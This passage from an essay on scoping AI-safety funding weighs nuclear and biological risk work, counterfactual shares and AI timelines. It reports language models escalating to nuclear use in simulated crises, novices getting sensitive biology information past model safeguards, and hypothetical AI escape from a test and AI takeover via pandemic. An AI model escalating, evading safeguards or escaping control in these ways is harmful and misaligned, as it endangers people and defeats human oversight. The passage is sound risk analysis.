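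Counting the direct harm from a pandemic designed with an AI system's help brings an origin test into the contribution criterion, although counting it seems natural because the pandemic would be a catastrophe and part of the transition to advanced AI. If two pandemics would kill the same number of people and disrupt AI development equally, the defences would get more credit for preventing the one whose designer used a chatbot.

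80,000 Hours seems to favour the broader view, since it said in its 2025 announcement that it still planned to advise on helping biosecurity go well "in a world of transformative AI". An organisation that takes the narrower view should still count the deaths somewhere, for example in a separate biosecurity budget. Otherwise a cause-neutral funder could reject good defences just because of how it labels the benefit.

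Published estimates of AI risk can be ambiguous in the same way. Toby Ord mentions deliberate misuse of powerful systems and a gradual handover of power to AI as threats, but *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* finds it unclear whether his one-in-ten figure for unaligned AI includes them. A funder who starts from Ord's figure and adds a separate term for misuse may therefore count some of the harm twice.

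### Great-power war as a risk factor

Ord defines an existential risk as one "that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* paraphrases his definition of an existential risk factor as a situation, state of affairs or event that may not be an existential risk itself but can increase the probability of an existential catastrophe. Great-power war is an example, and it can make AI outcomes worse whatever starts it. A security factor reduces the probability of an existential catastrophe. Ord's examples of security factors include strong institutions for avoiding existential risk, and peace between great powers.

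To measure the importance of great-power war, Ord asks readers to take their own estimate of existential risk over the next hundred years. He then asks how much of it would disappear if they knew that the great powers would not fight each other in that time. If X is an existential catastrophe and W is a great-power war, this is:

contribution of war to existential risk = Pr(X) − Pr(X | no W)

*Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* quotes Ord's estimate that the total existential risk is about one in six, and his guess that a tenth of it would disappear without war. By these estimates, war contributes about one in sixty, or 1.7 percentage points, which is more than most of the specific risks he examined.

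Some risk factors come in degrees. International tension can be higher or lower without ever leading to war, and Ord thinks that even the threat of a breakdown in the international order may be a risk factor. For these, the equivalent calculation is:

contribution of tension = Pr(X | tension at its present level) − Pr(X | tension at its lowest achievable level)

A funder also wants to know how much a small drop in tension from its current level would reduce the risk, since a single grant won't bring tension down to the lowest achievable level.

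*On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* argues that there isn't much of a distinction between existential risks (x-risks) and the factors that raise them. If Y is a risk factor for X, then Pr(X | Y) > Pr(X). This is mathematically equivalent to Pr(Y | X) > Pr(Y), so X could equally be called a risk factor for Y. The post also gives climate change as an example of something that belongs in both categories. The equivalence is correct, but it is about correlation. Rain is more likely on days when people carry umbrellas, but taking the umbrellas away wouldn't prevent rain. A funder needs to know whether preventing Y would make X less likely, which can't be determined from either inequality.

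Ord's thought experiment has a similar problem, because he asks how the risk would change if readers *knew* there would be no war. Anyone who learned that the great powers would stay at peace for a century would also have good evidence that their governments had become more cooperative, and such governments would probably manage AI better too. A diplomat who prevents one war hasn't changed the governments in that way, so her work may help less than the thought experiment suggests.

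His figure also covers every kind of existential catastrophe. Suppose that half of war's contribution comes through its effects on AI, perhaps because governments at war would rush unsafe systems into use. That leaves about 0.0083. No separate loss term is needed, because an existential catastrophe destroys the whole value of the outcome. A peace programme that removed 1% of the risk of great-power war, with a counterfactual share of 0.5, would contribute 0.0083 × 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.00004, the same as the pandemic defences on the narrow view. To match the alignment research in the first table, it would have to remove 6% of that risk on the same budget.

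That is a lot to expect from one grant, when every great power already employs diplomats to avoid such wars. Ord himself prioritises targeted work over broad work because targeted work is more neglected. A factor can be one of the largest contributors to existential risk and still offer a small funder few good opportunities.

### When someone else would have done the work

The counterfactual share accounts for displacement, which happens when one organisation's money or staff replaces what others would have supplied. An institute that hires an alignment researcher away from a similar institute adds very little alignment research overall. In the worked example, half of the alignment research would have happened anyway, perhaps at AI companies, while a fifth of the pandemic defences would have.

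The estimate should also include what the other funder does with the money it didn't have to spend. Suppose a project would do 10 units of good, and there is a 60% chance that a second funder would have paid for it. The first funder's counterfactual share is 40%, worth 4 units. If the second funder now supports the next project on its list, which would do 6 units of good, the first funder has also caused 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 units, for a total of 7.6. But if the second funder spends the money on an art museum, the total for AI outcomes stays at 4. The counterfactual share alone therefore understates an organisation's contribution in a field where most funders share the same goal.

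Staff can make the same kind of estimate for job placements. If an applicant would otherwise have done almost equally useful work, placing her in an AI safety job adds only the difference in value between the two jobs. It adds more if someone equally good fills the other job.

*Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* raises the possibility that people should judge projects by their absolute importance for the end goal, and not by conjectures about what others will do. These conjectures are weak, since funders seldom publish lists of the grants they would have made if others had not stepped in. But ignoring displacement means giving every project a share of 1, which overestimates contributions most in crowded fields, where a new organisation changes least, so a rough guess of 0.2 or 0.8 is probably better.

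### Sharing credit between organisations

Suppose one organisation designs a device to check whether data centres are obeying an AI treaty, and another has the contacts to persuade governments to adopt it. If the device and the contacts are useless without each other, the whole benefit depends on each organisation. Each therefore has a counterfactual share of 100%, and the shares add up to 200%. If instead either of two organisations could have done the whole job alone, both have a counterfactual share of zero, even though the job got done.

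The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s, divides a benefit into shares that always add up to the whole. It is the average of what each organisation adds when it joins the project, taken over every possible order of joining. Suppose the device's designers (A) could achieve 2 units of good alone, the organisation with the contacts (B) could achieve 1 unit alone, and together they could achieve 10:

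| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| B first, then A | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5.5 | 4.5 | 10 |

The counterfactual contributions are 9 for A (the total falls from 10 to 1 without it) and 8 for B (the total falls from 10 to 2). If both organisations put these figures in their annual reports, a donor who added them up would get 17, though the two achieved only 10 together. Shapley values add up to the actual total, which makes them a good way to report past impact.

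An organisation deciding on its own scope should normally use its counterfactual contribution. Suppose B has already committed to the treaty project, and A could leave it for a different AI project worth 7 units. If A stays, the two organisations achieve 10 units. If it leaves, they achieve 7 + 1 = 8. A should therefore stay. It would reach this decision by comparing 7 with its counterfactual contribution of 9, but if it compared 7 with its Shapley value of 5.5, it would leave.

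This reasoning takes B's plans as fixed, so it can fail if B is still deciding. Suppose B also has an alternative worth 7 units. Each organisation may reason that the other will join the treaty project, and that its contribution there (9 or 8) would exceed 7. Both then join and achieve 10 units, when they could have achieved 14 by pursuing their alternatives. Comparing those alternatives with their Shapley values, which are both below 7, would have revealed the mistake. It would be simpler for the two to compare the totals together before either commits.

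Scope decisions often fall between these cases. They last for years, and other organisations may see them and respond. An organisation in that position has to estimate what others will do once they know its plans.

### How the date of advanced AI changes the estimate

Any estimate also depends on when advanced AI arrives. Consider a project that pays off in ten years, such as training a generation of arms-control specialists, and one that pays off within a year, such as testing a current model for dangerous abilities. The contributions here are invented:

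| Project | Advanced AI in 3 years | Advanced AI in 20 years | Equal chance of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays off in 10 years | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |
| Pays off in 1 year | 0.0002 | 0.00005 | 0.000125 |

If AI arrives in three years, the slow project contributes nothing because nobody will have finished the training. If AI arrives in twenty years, the fast project contributes less because the model it tested will be out of date, although some of the methods may still be useful. With these numbers, the fast project is the better choice if the chance of AI arriving in three years is above about 64%.

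The correct method is to estimate the contribution separately for each date and weight the results by probability. If an organisation used the average of the two dates instead, which is 11.5 years, the slow project would have paid off by then, so it would seem to contribute the full 0.0004, twice its true expected value.

The current forecast from 80,000 Hours gives a higher probability to 2030 to 2035 than to an earlier date, but gives neither a majority and has no figure for anything later. A ten-year project that starts in late 2026 produces its results in late 2036, so its value depends on that missing figure. The forecast is compatible with 45% by 2030 and 49% between 2030 and 2035, which leaves 6% for later dates or never. It is also compatible with 15% and 25%, which leaves 60%. If the slow project in the table would contribute 0.0004 in those later cases, its expected contribution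 is 0.000024 on the first set of numbers and 0.00024 on the second, so two colleagues who both accept the forecast could disagree tenfold about the project's expected contribution.

On Rodriguez's much shorter timeline, the ten-year project contributes almost nothing. Forecasts also change faster than long projects finish, so an organisation that dropped and restarted slow projects whenever forecasts changed would never complete any.

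The counterfactual share also depends on when advanced AI is expected to arrive, because others might do the same work later. Suppose a second research group would reach the same result two years after the first. Having the result earlier then matters only if advanced AI arrives during those two years. If the chance of that is 10% in each year, the counterfactual share is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. Someone who is almost certain that advanced AI will arrive in those two years would put the share close to 1.

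Preventing dangers such as war can be more valuable if advanced AI arrives later. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) separates state risks from step risks. A state risk builds up for as long as a dangerous situation lasts, such as countries keeping nuclear arsenals pointed at each other. A step risk comes with a particular transition, such as the creation of superintelligent AI. If the chance of a great-power war is 1% a year (again an invented figure), the chance of one before advanced AI arrives is about 3% over three years and 18% over twenty. Work that immediately cut the yearly chance by a tenth would reduce those figures by about 0.3 and 1.7 percentage points. An organisation that came to expect advanced AI in three years instead of twenty should therefore count such work as contributing much less to good AI outcomes, even if it thought war just as likely in any given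 year.

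## Which nuclear-risk work would each criterion include?

Before an organisation can classify a nuclear project, it has to know how the project's danger connects to AI. There are three possible routes:

- AI raises the risk of nuclear war. For example, a military might trust a faulty AI warning system, or use AI to hunt for a rival's missiles.
- Nuclear danger and great-power rivalry change how governments and companies develop AI. A government that fears for its nuclear deterrent might rush an unsafe system into use, or attack a rival's data centres.
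- A nuclear war interrupts or distorts the transition to advanced AI. It could destroy chip factories and leave harsher governments in charge of whatever AI research continued.

An origin criterion includes only work on how AI could make nuclear war more likely. A contribution criterion includes work on rivalry and on the aftermath of a war. It also includes work on wars that AI helps to cause, if the organisation counts the direct harm from them as a bad AI outcome. None of the three routes matters under a topical criterion.

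Each criterion would include or exclude four kinds of nuclear-risk work as follows. "Ordinary arms control" here means treaties that limit nuclear warheads and missiles and let inspectors check them.

| Work | Topical criterion | Origin criterion | Contribution criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping launch decisions under human control | In: it sets limits on AI | In: the harm would come from relying on AI | Low for another pledge, higher for rules on AI advice and warning systems |
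| Studying whether AI could locate or disable retaliatory forces | In: it studies what AI can do | In: AI would be what weakened deterrence | Potentially high, because the answer affects how hard states race, but some findings could do harm |
| US-China crisis communication | Out for a general hotline, in for a channel about AI incidents | Disputed: AI would cause only some of the crises | Probably in for both, if officials would use them |
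| Ordinary arms control | Out: its subject is warheads and missiles | Mostly out: the weapons are older than modern AI | Disputed: it could ease rivalry, but it is slow |

### Human control over launch decisions

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having said, in some form, that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The other two are Israel and North Korea.

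Governments may never have wanted to give AI control over nuclear launches. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) notes that US law calls for a human in the loop, and that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch. It also cites a study of over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. It argues that the agreement came easily because neither leader would have considered handing over such a decision. If that is right, a campaign for another pledge has a low counterfactual share, since it would mostly get governments to promise what they already intended.

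But a pledge about the final decision doesn't cover the advice that comes before it. Jensen and colleagues warn that language models may still shape the assessments and options that reach decision-makers. AI Frontiers replies that no political leader would blindly follow a machine against their own judgement. That seems right when a president knowingly consults a chatbot, but a president may not know that an analyst used one to draft the options. Rules for how military staff use these tools, and tests of the warning systems they rely on, would therefore contribute more than another pledge.

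### Language models in simulated crises

The nuclear research most obviously about AI puts language models in charge of imaginary countries. For *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 two-sided crisis games among three models, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from a ladder of 30 options, from total surrender to thermonuclear launch. Each side also announced an intention, which didn't have to match its action. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was an accident.

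Payne's best-known figure, 95%, is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which includes alerts and posturing. AI Frontiers repeats the misreading that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time. The models used nuclear weapons less often than that, though the figures are still alarming. Claude Sonnet 4 crossed the threshold for tactical use in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full strategic nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulated accidents escalated an already extreme choice.

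Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit, so it might have passed as restrained in a safety test without a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the other scenario details. There were also only 21 games, and the models played leaders with assigned personalities, one of them risk-tolerant, which may explain some of the aggression.

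Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked many more questions in a much simpler format. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half on escalation and the rest on arms control, proliferation and non-proliferation. Eight models chose from fixed options, and the researchers asked every question five times with the options in random order, collecting about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, no model chose nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers, but the models chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

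These results differ partly because one study counts single answers and the other counts whole games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with an independent 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games. That is still far below the 64% to 86% in his tournament, so the scripts, the opponents or the models must explain the rest of the gap.

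The larger study also found that the answers were unstable. A model gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Models also recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, but in about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that such differences between countries may reflect real differences in strategy rather than bias.

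The researchers had no human answers for comparison, and the multiple-choice format left out options a real adviser might suggest, such as private signals or a request for more information. Those omissions may have distorted the results on arms control, where two of the models declined to cooperate about 70% of the time. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the questions, the models picked it in 14 of 24 arms-control responses. All 14 proposed conditional cooperation, so some of the apparent refusals may have been requests for better terms.

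The most AI-related of this work probably does not contribute the most. The benchmark is closer than Payne's tournament to how a ministry might use a model, and a procurement office could use the benchmark's published scenarios to test its own system. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each deployed system separately, since its instructions and documents may make it behave differently from the base model. Helping one defence ministry do that would probably contribute more than another tournament. Other funders also already pay for this kind of research. AI Frontiers describes scores of projects on AI's tendencies in nuclear crises and lists the US Department of Defense, Anthropic, the Carnegie Corporation and Open Philanthropy among their funders.

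### Could AI end nuclear deterrence?

Deterrence between nuclear powers depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still reply with a devastating one. An attacker could remove a rival's capability by destroying all its weapons at once, cutting the networks that carry launch orders, or building missile defences that stop the reply. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that AGI probably won't make any of these possible.

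Submarines are the hardest target because they hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and modern designs are very quiet. Each can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who missed one submarine could still lose many cities. AI could help more against missiles on trucks, since it can sift satellite images far faster than human analysts. But the defender has cheap countermeasures, such as netting over roads, decoys and faster driving.

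Winter-Levy said that the United States was discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a missile defence system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but couldn't stop an arsenal the size of Russia's. He thought that cyberattacks on command networks were the most plausible way for AI to make a difference, and the hardest to assess. Even a successful cyberattack might not prevent retaliation, because British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to fire if the country has been destroyed. An attacker would have to get all of this right at once and could never rehearse it against the real target.

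Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks these obstacles are a matter of cost, which AI could reduce. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can always add missiles for less than the defence spends to stop them. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 by doing most of the design and engineering, the defence would have the advantage. He expects that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s for a country with a large lead in AI. That country could then afford satellites that detect submarines' wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space.

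In his example, the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, but he forecasts only a tenfold cut. That would bring the price down to $1 million, the same as the missile's, and an attacker could then add decoys, which Winter-Levy says are often much cheaper than interceptors. The argument about submarines also depends on technologies that have not yet worked at this scale. Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the better argument if AI progress is gradual enough for rivals to respond.

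If one country's AI improved faster than other countries could adapt, a first strike could at times look possible. The danger is greatest if the AI gets better at analysing intelligence the country already collects, because rivals might not notice the improvement. By contrast, they could see a new network of ocean sensors and start building countermeasures.

Both sides of this debate expect trouble even if deterrence survives, because frightened states may build more warheads, let lower-ranking officers launch them, or plan to fire when warned of an attack, before any missile lands. Each of these makes an accident more likely.

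Whether AGI would undermine nuclear deterrence matters for AI outcomes because it affects what a state would gain by winning the AI race. According to a commentary published by LawAI, a research institute, the winner will not "rule the world" if AGI leaves deterrence intact. If AGI threatens deterrence, everyone is in danger whoever wins, because states will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate. Either conclusion weakens the case for racing if leaders believe it. Good research on this question could therefore make governments more patient with AI safety, which is why its potential contribution to good AI outcomes is so high.

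A convincing paper on how to find submarines could also backfire, because it might encourage the leading country to try and would frighten the others. A funder who cares about AI outcomes should prefer work on how forces can survive, or on finding and closing cyber vulnerabilities in nuclear systems, which Lalwani recommends however fast AI develops. A topical criterion would treat a paper on finding submarines and a paper on protecting them alike, since both are about AI.

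### Preventive attack on rival AI projects

A state that expects to lose the AI race might try to stop it by force. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and co-authors described a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone should expect its rivals to sabotage its project. If every state expects this, none has much reason to make the bid. In principle, this could slow a dangerous race without a treaty.

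An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, objects that deterrence can't stop an AGI race because states would regard losing the race, and their sovereignty with it, as worse than the destruction they risk. Winter-Levy suggests almost the opposite, that leaders know what a nuclear war looks like but are much less sure that life under a rival's technological lead would be so bad. This disagreement is about what leaders fear most, and the answer may differ from one leader to the next.

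Timing is another difficulty. Pimpale argues that sabotage works only if it comes early, before the rival has trained systems smart enough to keep its lead. He adds that the most extreme measures, physical attacks on data centres or researchers, would probably start wars. But early on, a government has the least evidence about what its rival will achieve. AI Frontiers notes that outsiders can estimate a country's data-centre capacity but have great trouble judging what its AI can do. A government following this strategy might thus attack a project that would never have threatened it, or wait for better evidence until it was too late.

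Research on preventive attack is in scope under all three criteria because it concerns AI projects, fear of advanced AI creates the danger, and a mistaken attack could start a war and make every government more secretive about its AI. The most useful projects would help rivals distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial development. They could include ways to check how a data centre uses its chips, which would contribute to good AI outcomes even if nobody adopts Hendrycks's proposal.

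### Crisis communication and arms control

In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The next exchange was due by November.

Such a channel could help if, for example, an AI agent escaped from a test at an American company and broke into a Chinese military network. Winter-Levy warns that anything resembling a cyberattack on nuclear command systems could set off a spiral of escalation. A quick call explaining what had happened might prevent that, if officials in Beijing believed it. Payne's games illustrate the problem, although only between language models. Accidents occurred in 86% of the matches, and the opponent saw the aggressive move but didn't know it was unintended.

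A topical criterion includes the new AI channel but excludes an ordinary military hotline. Officials could use the hotline for both the escaped agent and a collision between two warships near Taiwan. Although the collision would have nothing to do with AI, a long confrontation over it could lead both governments to press their AI companies to move faster. The hotline might therefore contribute more to good AI outcomes than the AI channel, because it covers more kinds of crisis.

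How much a private funder can contribute depends largely on what is missing. The two governments can install their own hotlines, so paying for another would add nothing. The funder's money would be better spent on rehearsals, in which retired officials from both countries could work through an imaginary AI incident and find out whom each side would call, what evidence the caller would offer and why the other side might not answer.

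Ordinary arms control is harder to classify. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) reports that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals, and calls for new restraints. An origin criterion would exclude most treaties imposing such restraints, because nuclear arsenals are much older than modern AI, but it could include some. According to AI Frontiers, AI helps the newest hypersonic weapons steer around sensors and defences, and these weapons can cut leaders' response time from roughly 15–30 minutes to less than ten. A treaty limiting them would be in scope, but one limiting older missiles would not, even if it reduced the risk of war just as much.

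Pimpale suggests that a treaty could cap the satellites and interceptors that threaten deterrence, or the computing power that militaries use for AI research. An organisation using a contribution criterion would include work on either treaty if it expected the treaty to change how AI develops. Governments that worry less about a surprise attack have less reason to hurry AI into their armed forces, and inspectors and negotiators may learn things that a later agreement on AI could use. But Pimpale sees a serious problem with incentives, because a country with a clear lead has no reason to accept limits that help only its rival. If so, talks are more promising before any country has a clear lead, which is a reason to start early because they take time.

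An organisation that expects advanced AI within a few years should probably include projects on inspection methods that AI agreements could soon reuse, and exclude general campaigns for smaller arsenals. One that expects it in the 2040s could reasonably include both.

### Money and the size of the risk

The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest private funders of nuclear risk reduction, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord wrote that the foundation had been providing nearly half of the field's philanthropic money.

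When a large funder leaves, the remaining grants tend to matter more. Suppose a funder is considering a good project, and each of two other foundations has an independent 40% chance of paying for it instead. The chance that neither would pay is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is the funder's counterfactual share. If one of the foundations leaves, the share rises to 0.6, and the same grant contributes about 1.7 times as much. Governments still spend far more on nuclear security than foundations do, but they seldom pay for criticism of their own policies or for private meetings with retired generals from rival countries.

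The gap may be larger for some nuclear projects than for others. A project on language models in nuclear crises can apply to both nuclear funders and funders interested in AI, whereas a project on missile inspections may be able to apply only to nuclear funders. MacArthur's departure could therefore have raised the counterfactual share most for the nuclear work that a topical criterion excludes.

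However, nuclear war seems far less likely than AI to cause an existential catastrophe. Ord put the chance of such a catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI but only about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. He has since written that nuclear risk has risen, partly because of the war in Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. On his original figures, eliminating all existential risk from nuclear war would be worth only as much as removing 1% of the risk from AI.

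That comparison is a good reason to prefer AI work to nuclear work whose only benefit is preventing nuclear extinction. But it leaves out wars that humanity survives. Suppose (the numbers are invented, apart from Ord's 10%) that there is a 5% chance of a nuclear war before advanced AI arrives, and that such a war would raise the existential risk from AI from 10% to 14%, because the survivors would be poorer, trust each other less and have fewer safety researchers. The possibility of war would then add 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002, or 1 in 500, to the existential risk from AI, which is twice Ord's figure for nuclear war itself.

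Nuclear war could also improve AI outcomes. A war that destroyed the world's most advanced chip factories might delay AI by decades, and the survivors might use the time to make it safer. Harm seems more likely, since safety rules would be harder to agree on in a ruined and hostile world, but there is little evidence either way. An organisation confident that the war would improve AI outcomes would have to count preventing it as a negative contribution to those outcomes, even though the war could kill hundreds of millions of people. A cause-neutral funder would count those deaths separately and still want to prevent the war.

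## Which biological-risk work would each criterion include?

Someone who wants to start a pandemic needs knowledge, materials and laboratory skill. AI mostly affects the knowledge. If a lack of knowledge has held back most would-be attackers, AI could make engineered pandemics much more likely, and a lot of work on preventing them would help AI go better. If the obstacle has been skill or materials, AI changes the risk less.

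### Tests on a screen

The most frequently cited evidence is the Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025). Its questions test knowledge of how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, which virologists mostly learn at the bench and rarely write down. Experts wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. The version in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a language model, has 279 questions, 172 of which require looking at an image.

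*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own areas scored 22.1%. Strict marking helps explain the experts' low score. Each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and a correct answer has to pick out all the true ones. With five statements, someone who judges each one correctly 74% of the time would get about 22% of the questions right, and someone who manages 85% would get about 44%. The model is clearly ahead, but by less than the twofold difference in scores suggests.

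A model's score doesn't measure how much it would help a person. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

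### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this help carries over to physical work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

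The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. These results show no sign that AI helped, but nine successes in total are very little evidence. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the internet group would succeed. They calculate that, with success so rare, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

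The AI group did better on some of the less demanding measures. It got further through the steps of most tasks, and 68.8% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Using a statistical model fitted afterwards, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results suggest that mid-2025 models are unlikely to give novices a very large benefit, but could give them a moderate one.

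Some readers took the result as evidence that hands-on skill is a strong barrier. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, dispute this on behalf of a team from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice. For one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials, of whom only 12 (21%) succeeded. They found that only 29 had followed an approach that could have worked. If those 29 are the right comparison, the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%.

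According to the same team, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. A new trial might therefore find a larger effect, but nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Better advice in old conversations is weaker evidence than a novice succeeding in the lab. Shortly before, SecureBio staff had also argued in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) that lab inexperience is a poor security strategy.

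### Why the findings differ

AI companies have to choose their safeguards before anyone can run a long trial on the newest model. In a test by Anthropic, participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Anthropic then introduced stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that its AI would help people with a basic scientific education try to make such weapons, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026).

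In its 2026 system cards (safety reports published with new models), Anthropic treats its threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons as reached, but not its threshold for novel ones. The second judgement is consistent with the published science, as Chan and colleagues know of no study in which researchers used AI to design a new human pathogen from start to finish and confirmed in the laboratory that it worked.

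These findings are compatible. A trial's result is null when the evidence doesn't show that AI helps, whereas Anthropic adds protections when it can't rule out that AI helps, so the same weak evidence can lead to both. The on-screen tests also leave out problems that arise with real cells and equipment.

Novices also have to come up with their own questions, whereas experts write the benchmark questions. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice a wrong answer. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than the people using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

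Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Richard Moulange, whom 80,000 Hours interviewed in early 2026, thinks AI gives the most dangerous boost to mid-tier actors rather than amateurs. Chan and colleagues make a similar distinction. Someone with university training can ask better questions and check the answers, and an organised group can pool its members' skills. A state weapons programme already has experts, so it gains proportionally less, although even a small gain could matter in a well-equipped laboratory.

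Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks current chatbots have a relatively limited net effect on biological risk, according to the Greek outlet enikos.gr, which cites an interview with the New York Times. He thinks this could change as models built specifically for biology improve.

An organisation setting its scope can reasonably assume that AI already raises biological risk somewhat, mainly by helping people who have some training, and that AI will raise the risk further. The evidence doesn't show whether AI is involved in a twentieth of the risk or half of it.

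### Five defences

Three of the main defences against a pandemic are physical or medical: protective equipment such as respirators, far-UVC lamps, and pathogen surveillance. Far-UVC lamps disinfect the air in occupied rooms with a type of ultraviolet light that barely penetrates skin, although researchers are still studying its long-term safety. Pathogen surveillance means looking for outbreaks early, for example by sequencing genetic material in sewage. The other two, safeguards in AI models and screening of DNA orders, are meant to stop an attacker from making the pathogen.

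| Defence | Topical criterion | Origin criterion | Contribution criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in AI models | In: they change what AI systems will do | In: the harm would come through an AI system's help | In, but companies already pay for much of this work |
| DNA synthesis screening | Out, except for research on AI-designed sequences | In, if AI makes misuse of DNA appreciably more likely | Probably in, especially where current rules leave gaps |
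| Protective equipment | Out: its subject is masks and filters | Disputed: AI worsens some pandemics but not natural ones | Disputed: it depends on AI's share of the risk |
| Far-UVC air disinfection | Out: its subject is lamps and buildings | Disputed, for the same reason | Disputed, and installation may take too long |
| Pathogen surveillance | Out, unless AI does the analysis | Disputed, for the same reason | Disputed: a warning helps only if someone acts on it |

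The origin criterion doesn't specify how large AI's part in a harm must be. Read literally, it would include every defence against engineered pandemics if AI increased the danger from them even slightly. A stockpile of respirators would count, for example, even if a chatbot had only saved an attacker a few hours of reading. An organisation that doesn't want to include such work has to set a threshold.

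Model safeguards include training a system to refuse certain requests, filtering its output, and giving only vetted researchers access to its full abilities. They work only while the developer controls the model. Chan and colleagues point out that a developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw access once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system). Some models work on genetic sequences instead of language and don't represent a user's intent, so developers can't simply train them to refuse. One analysis that Chan and colleagues cite found that 61.5% of the biological AI tools it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

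A funder who pays for another filter at a leading AI company may add little, because the company has its own reasons to build one and the filter wouldn't cover open models. With independent tests of safeguards, or research on making open models safer, a larger share of the benefit should depend on the funder's money.

The physical defences work wherever the pathogen came from, so they can make up for failures in the model safeguards. This is a large part of their value to someone worried about AI.

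Respirators may also make it harder for an AI system to seize control. In the fictional scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a global pandemic follows an AI's escape. If respirators let people keep working through an outbreak, a pathogen would be less useful as a weapon to an AI or to a group using an AI. But a system capable enough to defeat humanity would probably have other methods, so respirators might reduce the risk of takeover only slightly.

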